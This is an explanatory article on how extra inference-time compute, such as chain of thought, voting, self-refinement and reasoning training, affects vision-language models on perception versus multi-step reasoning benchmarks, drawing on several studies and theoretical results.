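# Does inference-time compute help perception less than multi-step reasoning, and how does the choice of benchmark affect the answer?

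## What inference-time compute is and how models read images

Inference-time compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation that a trained AI model uses to answer one question. It is separate from the far larger computation used in training, and a user can change it from one question to the next without altering the model. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and runs its network once for each new token. The simplest way to use more compute on a question is therefore to have the model write more before its answer. Users can also have it answer several times or check its own work.

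Using more compute in these ways greatly raises scores on mathematics and other problems with many steps. Results on questions about images are less consistent, and the improvement is often small when the hard part is reading the picture correctly. The apparent size of the difference depends partly on the benchmark, the fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score a model. Researchers usually measure the gain, which is accuracy with extra compute minus the accuracy of a baseline, in percentage points. The baseline is usually a direct answer, which the model gives without any reasoning text.

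### Ways to spend more compute on one question

Suppose a bar chart shows a bakery's quarterly sales for one year as 40, 60, 50 and 75 thousand dollars, and someone asks by what percentage sales grew from the first half of the year to the second. The halves total 100 and 125 thousand dollars, so the answer is 25%. A model that answers directly has to produce that figure without first writing out the steps.

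With a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer: 40 plus 60 is 100, 50 plus 75 is 125, the increase is 25, and 25 over 100 is 25%. Each step can then use the results already written. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting worked examples, usually eight, before the question. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only a final answer, but correctly answered 9 when the example included the steps. Many later experiments replace the examples with an instruction to think step by step.

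A single chain can contain a mistake, such as dividing the increase by 125 instead of 100 and arriving at 20%. Self-consistency guards against this by sampling several chains, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the most common final answer. Five chains about the bakery might end in 25%, 20%, 25%, 25% and 87.5% (the last from comparing the first quarter with the fourth), and the vote gives 25%. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain of 17.9 points. The baseline already used chain of thought, so the gain measures only what voting added.

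Voting needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It also needs the wrong chains to be wrong in different ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists correlated samples as the main weakness of voting, because if most chains contain the same error, voting selects a wrong answer with high apparent confidence.

Best-of-N also samples N answers, but keeps the one that a scoring model or a confidence measure ranks highest. A single correct chain can therefore be chosen even when the other four agree on 20%. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early version at OpenAI. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose with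 more samples up to about 400 per problem, then fell, apparently because a wider search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The same paper introduced GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps. The choice of scorer matters for images too. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, used either the model's own token probabilities or a separate model as judge, and they caution that a model scoring its own answers may overrate them.

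Self-refinement revises a single answer. The model drafts "20%", is prompted to criticise the draft, notes that it should have divided by the first-half total, and changes the answer to 25%. The loop stops when the critique finds nothing to fix or after a set number of rounds. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested this on seven tasks. Scores rose by about 20 points on average, but on mathematics the gain was zero for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The problem was the critique, since ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain on mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

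These methods differ widely in how long they take. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, timed them on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that accepts images. A direct answer took 0.1 seconds on average, a chain of thought 5.9, self-refinement 11.2 and self-consistency 44.8.

These methods use prompting and sampling and leave the model itself unchanged. Developers now also train models to reason at length without a special prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes doing this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 16 times, a program checks the final answers, and training then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. For the first model in the series, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward depended only on the correctness and format of the answer, not on the reasoning before it. The responses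 nevertheless grew longer during training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard math exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote across several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

Models of this kind usually have a thinking budget, a limit or setting that controls how much reasoning text they may write. The older form is a number of tokens. According to Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget of up to 32,768 tokens, while Gemini 3 and later models take a level instead, such as low or high. Anthropic's current Claude models adjust the amount of reasoning to the request, and the user can steer it with an effort setting. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects both a fixed token budget and a request to turn thinking off.

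If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, an evaluator can compare less reasoning with more but cannot get a baseline answer produced without reasoning. Even when reasoning can be turned off, some may remain. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash with a thinking budget of zero may still put reasoning-style text in its ordinary output.

### From pixels to a written answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most have a vision encoder, a language model and a small component that connects them, called a projector or adapter.

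The model receives the bakery chart as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for red, green and blue. The vision encoder typically cuts this grid into small square patches and turns them into a list of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. In the model that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines, the encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. Each vector corresponds to a place in the image, though it may also carry information about the surroundings (*ConvCue*, 2026).

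The projector converts these vectors into image tokens. The tokens have the same dimensions as word tokens, as *CWCD* (2026) explains for a system that writes chest X-ray reports, so the language model can place them in one sequence with the text of the question. Some models merge vectors to save computation; the Qwen series cuts their number to a quarter before they reach the language model. Image tokens still tend to outnumber text tokens, sometimes by 20 to 1 according to *AdaptVision* (2025).

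The language model then processes the image tokens and the question in a single pass, a stage that *LRCP* (2026) and other papers call prefilling. After that, it writes its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image tokens, the question and everything the model has written so far.

So the encoder normally runs once, before any reasoning text exists. When the chain of thought reaches "50 plus 75", the model is still working from the vectors it had before its first word. It can draw on them at every step, and a longer chain may make better use of them, but more text cannot restore a detail that the encoder lost. On a chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 80 over 280 pixels, bars of 50 and 52 differ in height by 7 pixels, which is half a patch. The language model can tell them apart only if the vectors preserve that difference.

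The question usually does not affect this stage either. The image tokens commonly come before the text, and the language model's causal mask stops each token from using any that come after it. The model therefore builds the same internal description of the chart whether the user asks about the third bar or the fourth.

Sampling does not change this, because all five chains about the bakery start from the same image tokens. If those tokens lead the model to read the third bar as 60, all five chains may add 60 and 75 and answer 35%, and the vote will then return 35%. Some systems let the model crop or zoom in on the image and encode the new view, so they use the extra compute to process the image as well as text.

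### Perception questions and multi-step questions

For a bar chart of sales in four quarters, "How high is the third-quarter bar?" is a perception question, because a model that has read the image correctly has almost nothing left to do. "By what percentage did sales grow from the first half to the second?" is a multi-step question, because after reading the chart correctly the model still has to do two additions, then a subtraction and a division that depend on the earlier results. One way to tell the two types apart is to imagine giving the model the four sales figures as text. The growth question would still need all its arithmetic, while the question about the third bar would need almost no work.

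The distinction between perception and reasoning is one of degree, and most real questions involve both. Reading the height of even one bar means finding the right label, following the top edge across to the axis, and judging where it falls between two gridlines, and a person or a model could write those down as steps. The growth question needs four good readings before the arithmetic can start. If a model reads each bar correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right on only about 66% of charts (0.9⁴), and on most of the others its answer would be wrong even with perfect arithmetic.

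Labels for whole benchmarks are even coarser. Sammani and colleagues describe perceptual tasks as those that do not require reasoning, but they class two of their six benchmarks, MMStar and HallusionBench, as tests of both perception and reasoning.

### How the question arose

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. It more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, but on a set of one-step problems the gains were very small or negative. Interest then grew in using inference-time compute as a substitute for bigger models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that extra compute could lift a small model above one 14 times larger on problems where the small model had some chance of success. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, reported that o1 solved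 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one sample each, 83% with a vote over 64 samples and 93% when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 samples. o1's predecessor, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

In the same announcement, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on two image benchmarks, by 9.1 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and by 10.1 on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems about pictures. Both require substantial reasoning, so it is unclear from the scores whether o1 read the images any better. During 2025 researchers applied the new training methods directly to image questions. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), one early attempt, included a test that rewarded longer answers. The answers grew much longer, but accuracy hardly changed. By December 2025 Ahmadpour and colleagues had compared the standard methods across several vision-language models and reported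 clear improvements on multi-step tasks but only limited ones on perception-focused benchmarks. The following year, Sammani and colleagues found that the extra compute can even lower accuracy on perceptual tasks.

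## Gains on perception and on multi-step questions, measured side by side

A fair comparison tests the same models on both kinds of question, using the same methods. If one team tests a strong model on mathematics and another tests a weak model on photographs, the difference in gain could come from the models. Ahmadpour and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks, but their results are weaker evidence of a smaller gain on perception than the results of the larger studies that followed.

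### The MathVista and MMBench results

The team tested three closed models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku) and three open models, which anyone can download (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Mulberry-8B). All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The methods were chain of thought, best-of-N, self-consistency, self-refinement and beam search. Beam search builds a chain one step at a time, scores several candidates for each step and continues only from the best ones.

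On MathVista, Gemini rose from 80.1% with direct answers to 89.6% with self-refinement, and Qwen rose from 68.3% to 79.6% with self-consistency. The best method depended on the model. Self-refinement also raised GPT-4o mini's score by 8.5 points, but it lowered the scores of all three open models by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Ahmadpour and colleagues suspect that weaker models cannot yet criticise their own work reliably. Self-consistency raised each open model's score by more than 10 points. Beam search changed no score by more than 1.5 points.

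On MMMU, best-of-N raised Qwen's accuracy from 36.7% to 42.4% when it used Qwen's own confidence to select answers, and to 47.1% when it used Gemini. Some of the larger gain therefore came from using a stronger model as the scorer, not from Qwen's extra samples.

MMBench, the study's perception benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 20 categories, such as image style, object localisation and celebrity recognition. The team ran only Qwen and Gemini on it and reported scores by category, without totals. The categories add up to 162 questions. Qwen answered 132 of them correctly with direct answers, 128 with chain of thought, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with self-consistency. Gemini's totals, in the same order, were 128, 138, 137 and 139.

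Here are the gains over direct answers, in percentage points:

| Model and method | MathVista | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, chain of thought | +4.7 | +0.4 | +6.2 |
| Gemini, self-consistency | +4.3 | +1.5 | +6.8 |
| Gemini, self-refinement | +9.5 | +6.6 | not given |
| Qwen, chain of thought | +1.4 | +1.4 | −2.5 |
| Qwen, self-consistency | +11.4 | +8.5 | +4.9 |
| Qwen, self-refinement | −0.5 | +0.9 | not given |

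Qwen's results fit the claim that inference-time compute helps perception less than multi-step reasoning, but Gemini's do not. Chain of thought and self-consistency both helped Gemini more on MMBench than on either of the reasoning benchmarks. Gemini's largest gain on MathVista came from self-refinement, for which the MMBench tables have no scores.

Gemini's gain on MMBench depends heavily on one category. Six of its ten extra correct answers with chain of thought are in attribute comparison, where it went from three right out of nine to all nine. Qwen got eight of those nine right with direct answers, so Gemini's low direct score there may be due to how it answered rather than to the difficulty of the images. Without that category, Gemini gained four questions out of 153, or 2.6 points. Qwen's loss with chain of thought is also concentrated in a few categories. It lost three answers in object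 localisation and three in future prediction, and gained two elsewhere.

Ahmadpour and colleagues think that most MMBench errors begin with a misreading of the image, which voting cannot correct, and that self-refinement does slightly better because the model can check the image again. They may be right, but they report no self-refinement figures on MMBench that would test this explanation. With 162 questions and two models, a few answers in one category can also change which benchmark shows the larger gain. This study alone does not establish that extra compute helps perception less than multi-step reasoning.

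### Thirteen open models on four benchmarks

Sammani and colleagues provide much better evidence. They tested 13 open models from four families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four of their six benchmarks fit fairly clearly under either multi-step reasoning or perception. WeMath (math problems with figures) and LogicVista (logic problems with pictures) test reasoning. RealWorldQA tests spatial understanding of real scenes, which is a form of perception. A-OKVQA asks about photographs, and the team counts it as perception, although its questions also require general knowledge.

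If a response did not contain an answer in the required format, the team gave the model its own reasoning and asked for only the answer, which made formatting mistakes less likely to count as wrong answers. They tested nine methods. Three were forms of chain of thought, one plain and two more structured. Another three were self-consistency with ten chains, self-refinement, and self-aggregation, in which the model reads four of its own chains and combines them. In two others, the model describes the image before it answers, either in prose or as a structured list of objects and relations. The ninth method repeats the question.

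The table gives each model's gain from chain of thought on the four benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the gain from self-consistency on RealWorldQA. The team did not report A-OKVQA scores for the InternVL models.

| Model | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA | A-OKVQA | RealWorldQA, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +20.5 | +5.4 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
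| Qwen3-VL-4B | +13.3 | +16.7 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +16.6 | +14.5 | +2.5 | −0.7 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +13.4 | +22.1 | −2.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +7.1 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +8.5 | +11.2 | −4.4 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +0.1 | +8.5 | −2.1 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | +9.2 | +9.4 | −1.4 | – | +1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +14.0 | +12.7 | −14.4 | – | −15.8 |
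| InternVL3.5-8B | +8.2 | +10.5 | −9.5 | – | −7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | +8.2 | +11.4 | −1.7 | – | −1.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | +7.0 | +6.7 | −8.9 | −0.7 | −5.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | +3.5 | +6.3 | −3.8 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| **Average** | **+10.0** | **+10.3** | **−4.4** | **−1.0** | **−2.3** |

With chain of thought, all 13 models improved on WeMath and 12 improved on LogicVista, with gains averaging about 10 points on each. On RealWorldQA, 12 of the 13 did worse. On A-OKVQA, eight of nine did worse, though only by about a point on average.

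Direct answers already scored between 82% and 91% on A-OKVQA, so having little room to improve could explain part of that result. It does not explain the RealWorldQA result, where baseline scores were between 61% and 77%. InternVL3.5-8B started from similar scores on WeMath (61.3%) and RealWorldQA (64.2%), but chain of thought raised its WeMath score by 8.2 points and lowered its RealWorldQA score by 9.5 points.

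The size of the average loss is less certain than its direction. Three models (InternVL3.5-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-4B) account for more than half of the total drop on RealWorldQA, and the other ten lost 2.4 points on average. The 13 models are also not independent tests, because models in the same family share much of their design and training. Still, chain of thought lowered the RealWorldQA average in all four families. Sammani and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2, a closed model, and found a weaker effect.

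### How the result depends on the method

On perception, self-consistency voting gave more mixed results than chain of thought. Six of the 13 models beat their direct answers on RealWorldQA and seven fell short. The average loss was 2.3 points, but most of it came from InternVL3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-8B, and the other 11 models lost about half a point on average. On A-OKVQA, six of nine models improved, one stayed the same and two got worse, for an average gain of 0.4 points. Sammani and colleagues describe the A-OKVQA results as almost uniformly at or below the baseline, which is fair for chain of thought but not for self-consistency.

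Voting (self-consistency) raised the RealWorldQA scores of 12 of the 13 models compared with a single chain. It seems to undo much of the damage a single chain does, without improving much on direct answers. On the multi-step benchmarks WeMath and LogicVista, voting raised all 13 models' scores over direct answers, by averages of 13.2 and 14.4 points. The gap between perception and multi-step questions is therefore slightly wider with voting than with a single chain, even though voting harms perception less.

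Self-refinement did the most damage, lowering every model's RealWorldQA score, by 10 points on average and by at least 20 for each of the three Qwen2.5-VL models. It raised the average score on WeMath by 9.2 points and on LogicVista by 11.4. At least for open models, these results are hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Ahmadpour and colleagues that self-refinement suits perception questions. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it includes a warning that the model's earlier solution may contain mistakes and an instruction to identify errors. This could easily lead a model to change its answer even when it had read the picture correctly.

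The kind of text a model writes also matters. When nine of the models described the image in full before answering, their average score fell by 0.3 points on WeMath and by 1.1 on both LogicVista and RealWorldQA. The descriptions took several seconds, and more than 20 seconds on the larger models. Repeating the question, which gives the model more input to process but no reasoning, changed the RealWorldQA average by 0.2 points and lowered the WeMath average by 1.5. The large gains on WeMath and LogicVista therefore came from working through the problem, not just from processing more tokens.

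These differences affect whether a small model can replace a large one. Qwen3-VL-4B with chain of thought outscored Qwen3-VL-32B with direct answers on WeMath (71.6% to 66.0%) and LogicVista (57.6% to 44.4%). On RealWorldQA, the 4B model's best score with any method was 72.6%, using self-consistency, while the 32B model scored 77.3% with direct answers that took 0.2 seconds each.

Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models benefit the most from extra compute. That holds for Qwen3-VL-2B on WeMath, where self-consistency raised its score from 35.5% to 64.3%. On LogicVista, however, chain of thought helped Qwen3-VL-32B the most, and Qwen3-VL-2B gained only a quarter as much.

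They also found a likely reason why some earlier studies saw no benefit from these methods in vision-language models. Two of the models in those studies, LLaVA-OneVision and SmolVLM2, often answered immediately even when instructed to reason first. A gain near zero can mean that the model never used the extra compute, so evaluators should check the outputs before concluding that reasoning did not help.

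### Differences between tasks

Results for whole benchmarks don't show how much results vary across perception tasks. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the comparison into 12 tasks, six they class as perception and six as reasoning. They drew 200 to 600 questions for each task from existing benchmarks and gave them to 14 models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered both directly and with a chain of thought.

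On average, chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics, 4.9 on questions that compare several images and 2.9 in science. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 points in object counting, 4.6 in visual grounding (giving the coordinates of a box around the thing a phrase describes) and 3.3 on questions that need general knowledge about a picture. Jin and colleagues describe the overall effect on perception as marginal or negative.

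One of their mathematics problems is to find x when four angles, x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, together make a straight line. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered directly, it chose 168. With a chain of thought, it wrote down that the angles add up to 180 degrees, put the fractions over a common denominator and got the correct answer, 144. The figure is easy to read, and nearly all the difficulty is in the algebra.

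Chain of thought helps with a task that has natural steps only if those steps address the part that the model gets wrong. Counting has natural steps, since a person can count objects one at a time. For a computer-generated scene of vehicles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed each object with its colour and counted seven, but there were nine. Writing a list keeps the tally in order, but the list cannot include an object that the model has not noticed.

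The general-knowledge questions come from A-OKVQA, so two separate teams have found that chain of thought lowers accuracy on this benchmark. The drop is larger here (3.3 points, compared with 1.0 in the study by Sammani and colleagues), perhaps because the models differ or because the sample has only 200 questions. Both teams classify A-OKVQA as a perception benchmark, but the label is loose. For example, one question asks for a famous man associated with the sport in the picture, so the model has to recognise tennis and then pick John McEnroe from a list that also contains two footballers and a golfer.

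Results also vary among the tasks that Jin and colleagues class as reasoning. On logic and algorithmic puzzles, chain of thought tended to help larger models and often hurt smaller ones, which is again hard to reconcile with the idea that small models benefit most. Chain of thought can also lead a large model away from a correct answer. In one puzzle, a hexagon contains six triangles, five with the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and one with its number missing. GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 3, when it answered directly. With chain of thought, it tried sums of opposite numbers, then averages, settled temporarily on 6 and finally answered 8.

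Jin and colleagues split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions to find out which part of such problems is hardest. Some, such as whether two shapes are similar, required the image, while others, such as solving an equation once its terms are known, needed only text. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote these smaller questions and GPT-4.1 screened them. In a manual check of 400, 93.0% of the mathematics questions and 88.5% of the logic questions were sound.

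Models did about 20% worse on the questions that required the image. Their scores on these questions also predicted their scores on the full problems better than their scores on the text questions did. So even on problems where chain of thought helps, much of the difference between strong and weak models is in how they handle the image.

The team sorted the errors that models made with chain of thought, separating cases where the model misread or overlooked something from cases where it perceived the content correctly but drew a wrong conclusion. Wrong conclusions from correctly perceived images made up more than 80% of the errors in the logic problems. For example, a model might read every number in the hexagon correctly and still fail to find the pattern. More thinking could in principle correct such errors, but the mixed results on logic puzzles suggest that these models often do not think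 well enough to do so.

### Models trained to reason

The comparisons so far use prompts to make models reason. For models trained to reason, the cleanest available test is to compare each with a version that lacks that training.

Jin and colleagues compared five open reasoning models, each with the model it was built from. Averaged over a wide range of tasks, the improvements were small. The team suspects that the developers trained mostly on mathematics problems and neglected other abilities. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved much more over Gemini 2.0 Flash, with gains across the reasoning tasks, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. Training for reasoning can therefore have much broader effects than it did in the open models of that period, although the large gains the team reports for Gemini are again in reasoning.

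A more recent comparison, which includes a current model, comes from medicine. *Sage-Med* (Hu, Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a new medical model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The paper also compares eight general-purpose models that reason before answering, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, with 21 that answer directly, using 45 public benchmarks of medical images and text.

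The reasoning models scored 16.0 points higher on benchmarks that require expert knowledge, 9.6 points higher on medical reasoning and 7.7 points higher on understanding text. They led on all 14 of these benchmarks. On the 22 benchmarks that the team counts as perception, the two groups of models were almost level, at 48.1% and 47.6%. The reasoning models were 1.8 points behind on general image understanding and 3.0 behind on questions about several images, but 1.1 ahead on specialised types of image such as ultrasound and retinal photographs.

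Reasoning models have their largest lead on MMMU-Med and MMMU-Pro-Med, which ask college-level questions about medical figures, so the division here is not between images and text. These questions also require a model to look at the figure, but much of the work comes afterwards.

This comparison between groups is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models also come from different developers, vary widely in size and learned from different data. GPT-6.2 Sol appears only among the reasoning models, with no version that answers directly, and it accounts for that group's entire lead on visual grounding. The reasoning models averaged 14.9% and the models that answer directly averaged 8.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 64.3%, while the other seven reasoning models averaged 7.8%. Its score shows that a current reasoning model can be far better at locating things in medical images, but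 it does not show that the reasoning made it better.

The Qwen3-VL series allows a closer comparison because its Thinking version, which reasons before answering, and its Instruct version, which answered directly in this test, come in the same sizes and use the same underlying model. In all four pairs that *Sage-Med* covers, the Thinking version did better on expert knowledge and medical reasoning and worse on both general and specialised image understanding. Model size and the underlying model can't explain these differences, but the two versions also differ in the last stages of their training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of extra compute at inference time.

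It also agrees with what Sammani and colleagues found when they changed only the prompt, asking Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL for a chain of thought. All four models improved on WeMath and LogicVista, and three of the four got worse on RealWorldQA. The other team compared models with and without reasoning training, on quite different images, and both teams saw scores rise on multi-step questions and mostly fall on perception.

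Another pair of medical reasoning models, QoQ-Med-VL, was built on the same underlying models as two Lingshu models, but scored 13.6 points lower on general image understanding and 5.4 points lower on medical reasoning. This comparison is less controlled than the one within Qwen3-VL, because separate teams trained the two series and may have used very different medical data. It still shows that a model trained for reasoning can be worse at both kinds of question.

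Gains from model size show a similar imbalance to gains from reasoning. *Sage-Med* compares the largest and smallest models in each of ten series. The largest scored 12.4 points higher on reasoning about text and 9.9 points higher on understanding text, but only 4.3 points higher on understanding images. In these medical tests, perception improved slowly with both model size and reasoning, which suggests that part of the difficulty lies in how the models learn to process images.

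## Why extra steps and extra samples help multi-step problems

Extra inference-time compute can help in two main ways. Writing out a step gives the model an intermediate result to build on, and drawing extra samples gives it more chances to reach the right answer. Both depend on conditions that multi-step problems meet more often than perception questions do.

### Written steps as working memory

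Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks with a fixed number of layers, and they generate each new token in one pass through those layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but does not raise the limit that the number of layers sets on how many operations can happen in sequence.

To answer the bakery question directly, a model has to do all the dependent arithmetic in one pass. With a chain of thought, it can write down the two half-year totals and use them in later passes. A large model has dozens of layers and can probably do a sum this short without writing anything down. But no fixed number of layers will always be enough if a problem can have any number of dependent steps.

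He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this with a puzzle that amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations. The model receives a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so the natural method is to work out the orientation after each one. The team trained small transformers on a symbolic version of the puzzle. Those that wrote down every intermediate orientation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the team replaced them with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 options.

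Models trained to answer without writing down intermediate orientations could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing.

### What the theorems prove and leave open

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that can be solved by a circuit of simple logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input. Adding a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens) helps very little. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can imitate any machine that reads symbols one by one and tracks which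 of a fixed set of states it is in, which is exactly what the rotation puzzle requires. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual formal standard for efficiency.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Three were combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and working out the output of a logic circuit. Fairly shallow models could do these with a chain of thought, but without one, models had to be very deep or failed altogether. The fourth task was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division. A single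 layer could do this without a chain of thought because the order of the additions doesn't matter, so a question can have many parts without needing many steps in sequence.

These theorems don't settle how real models behave. Both papers prove that suitable settings of a transformer's weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. The claim that no transformer can solve the rotation puzzle without a chain depends on a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits. The claim is also about inputs that grow without limit, while most benchmark questions are short.

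He et al. fill part of this gap with a theorem that applies to any transformer, regardless of training. Without the content of its chain, the model can do no better than the best shallow circuit, and it may do much worse. They also gave the rotation puzzle in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest solved 62% of the four-rotation puzzles with its full chain, while no model scored above 3% without one. But the models did just as badly without a chain on two variants that a shallow circuit can solve, including one in which the order of the moves makes no difference. A big drop without a chain therefore doesn't prove that a problem needs serial computation, since the model may not have learned the shallow solution.

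Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on mathematics benchmarks, but removing the chain of thought lowers accuracy sharply. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, apparently because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

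Filler preserves the chain's length but not its content, so the models' answers must have depended on that content and not just on the extra processing. The size of the loss is harder to interpret because these models were trained to reason before answering. A model trained to answer directly might do better than they did without a chain.

### Votes and independent errors

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a model working on a single chain of reasoning can recover from an early mistake only by revising that chain. Sampling several chains lets the model start over. Voting among their answers then helps more if the chains contain different mistakes.

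Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each sample is right with probability p, and that the samples are independent. For an odd number of votes n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly k votes are right, and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k. If each sample is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with 3 samples, 84% with 5 and 95% with 15. Voting lowers accuracy when most samples are wrong. At 40% accuracy per sample, a majority vote of 15 is right only 21% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it is more common than any single wrong answer.

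A model that scores 70% on a benchmark may not have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. If it always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the same 30% wrong, its score will still be 70% after voting over 15 samples.

*Diversity Matters* (Tong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a simple model. With probability λ, all the samples are copies of one answer, and otherwise they are independent. The gain from voting is then (1 − λ) times the gain from independent votes. In the example above, independent votes add 25 points, so the gain is 12.5 points when λ is 0.5 and 2.5 points when λ is 0.9.

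The team tested seven open vision-language models on six multiple-choice benchmarks of mathematics, diagrams and general visual reasoning. Voting over 16 direct answers often added less than a point, because the answers were nearly all the same. With chain of thought, voting added 2 to 4 points on average. The gain was generally smaller where a model's samples agreed more. The exception was MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark on which the models averaged about 30%. The team suspects that the models were often guessing on it.

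The theory predicts the direction of these results better than their size. Tong and colleagues describe the dependence between samples as weak, but their formula gives a gain of 3 points at 70% accuracy only if λ is 0.88. One likely reason is that real questions vary in difficulty, so voting improves accuracy on some and reduces it on those where the most common answer is wrong.

They also state too weak a condition for the theorem, saying that independent votes approach perfect accuracy whenever each sample does better than random guessing. If a model picks the right option out of four 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, it beats random guessing, but with enough samples the wrong option will still win the vote.

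Tong and colleagues think the samples agree because they contain the same misreading of the image. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the single-model test on text alone. The results therefore show that correlated answers limit voting, but not that images cause the correlation.

Combining different models gives more varied answers. Four models of similar size from different developers averaged 57.3% on the six benchmarks, and the best of them scored 61.3%. Their combined vote scored 63.8%, and choosing the answer of whichever model was most consistent across its own samples scored 66.6%. Voting with a weaker model can lower a strong model's score. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 80.6% alone but 73.2% when it shared the vote with the 3B version. Choosing the more consistent model's answer instead raised the pair's score to 84.8%.

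### When checking is easier than solving

A good way of checking answers can identify a correct one even when only a few samples reach it. If each independent sample has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 15 is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96.5%. A perfect checker would find a right answer whenever there is one, but a vote among the samples would often miss it.

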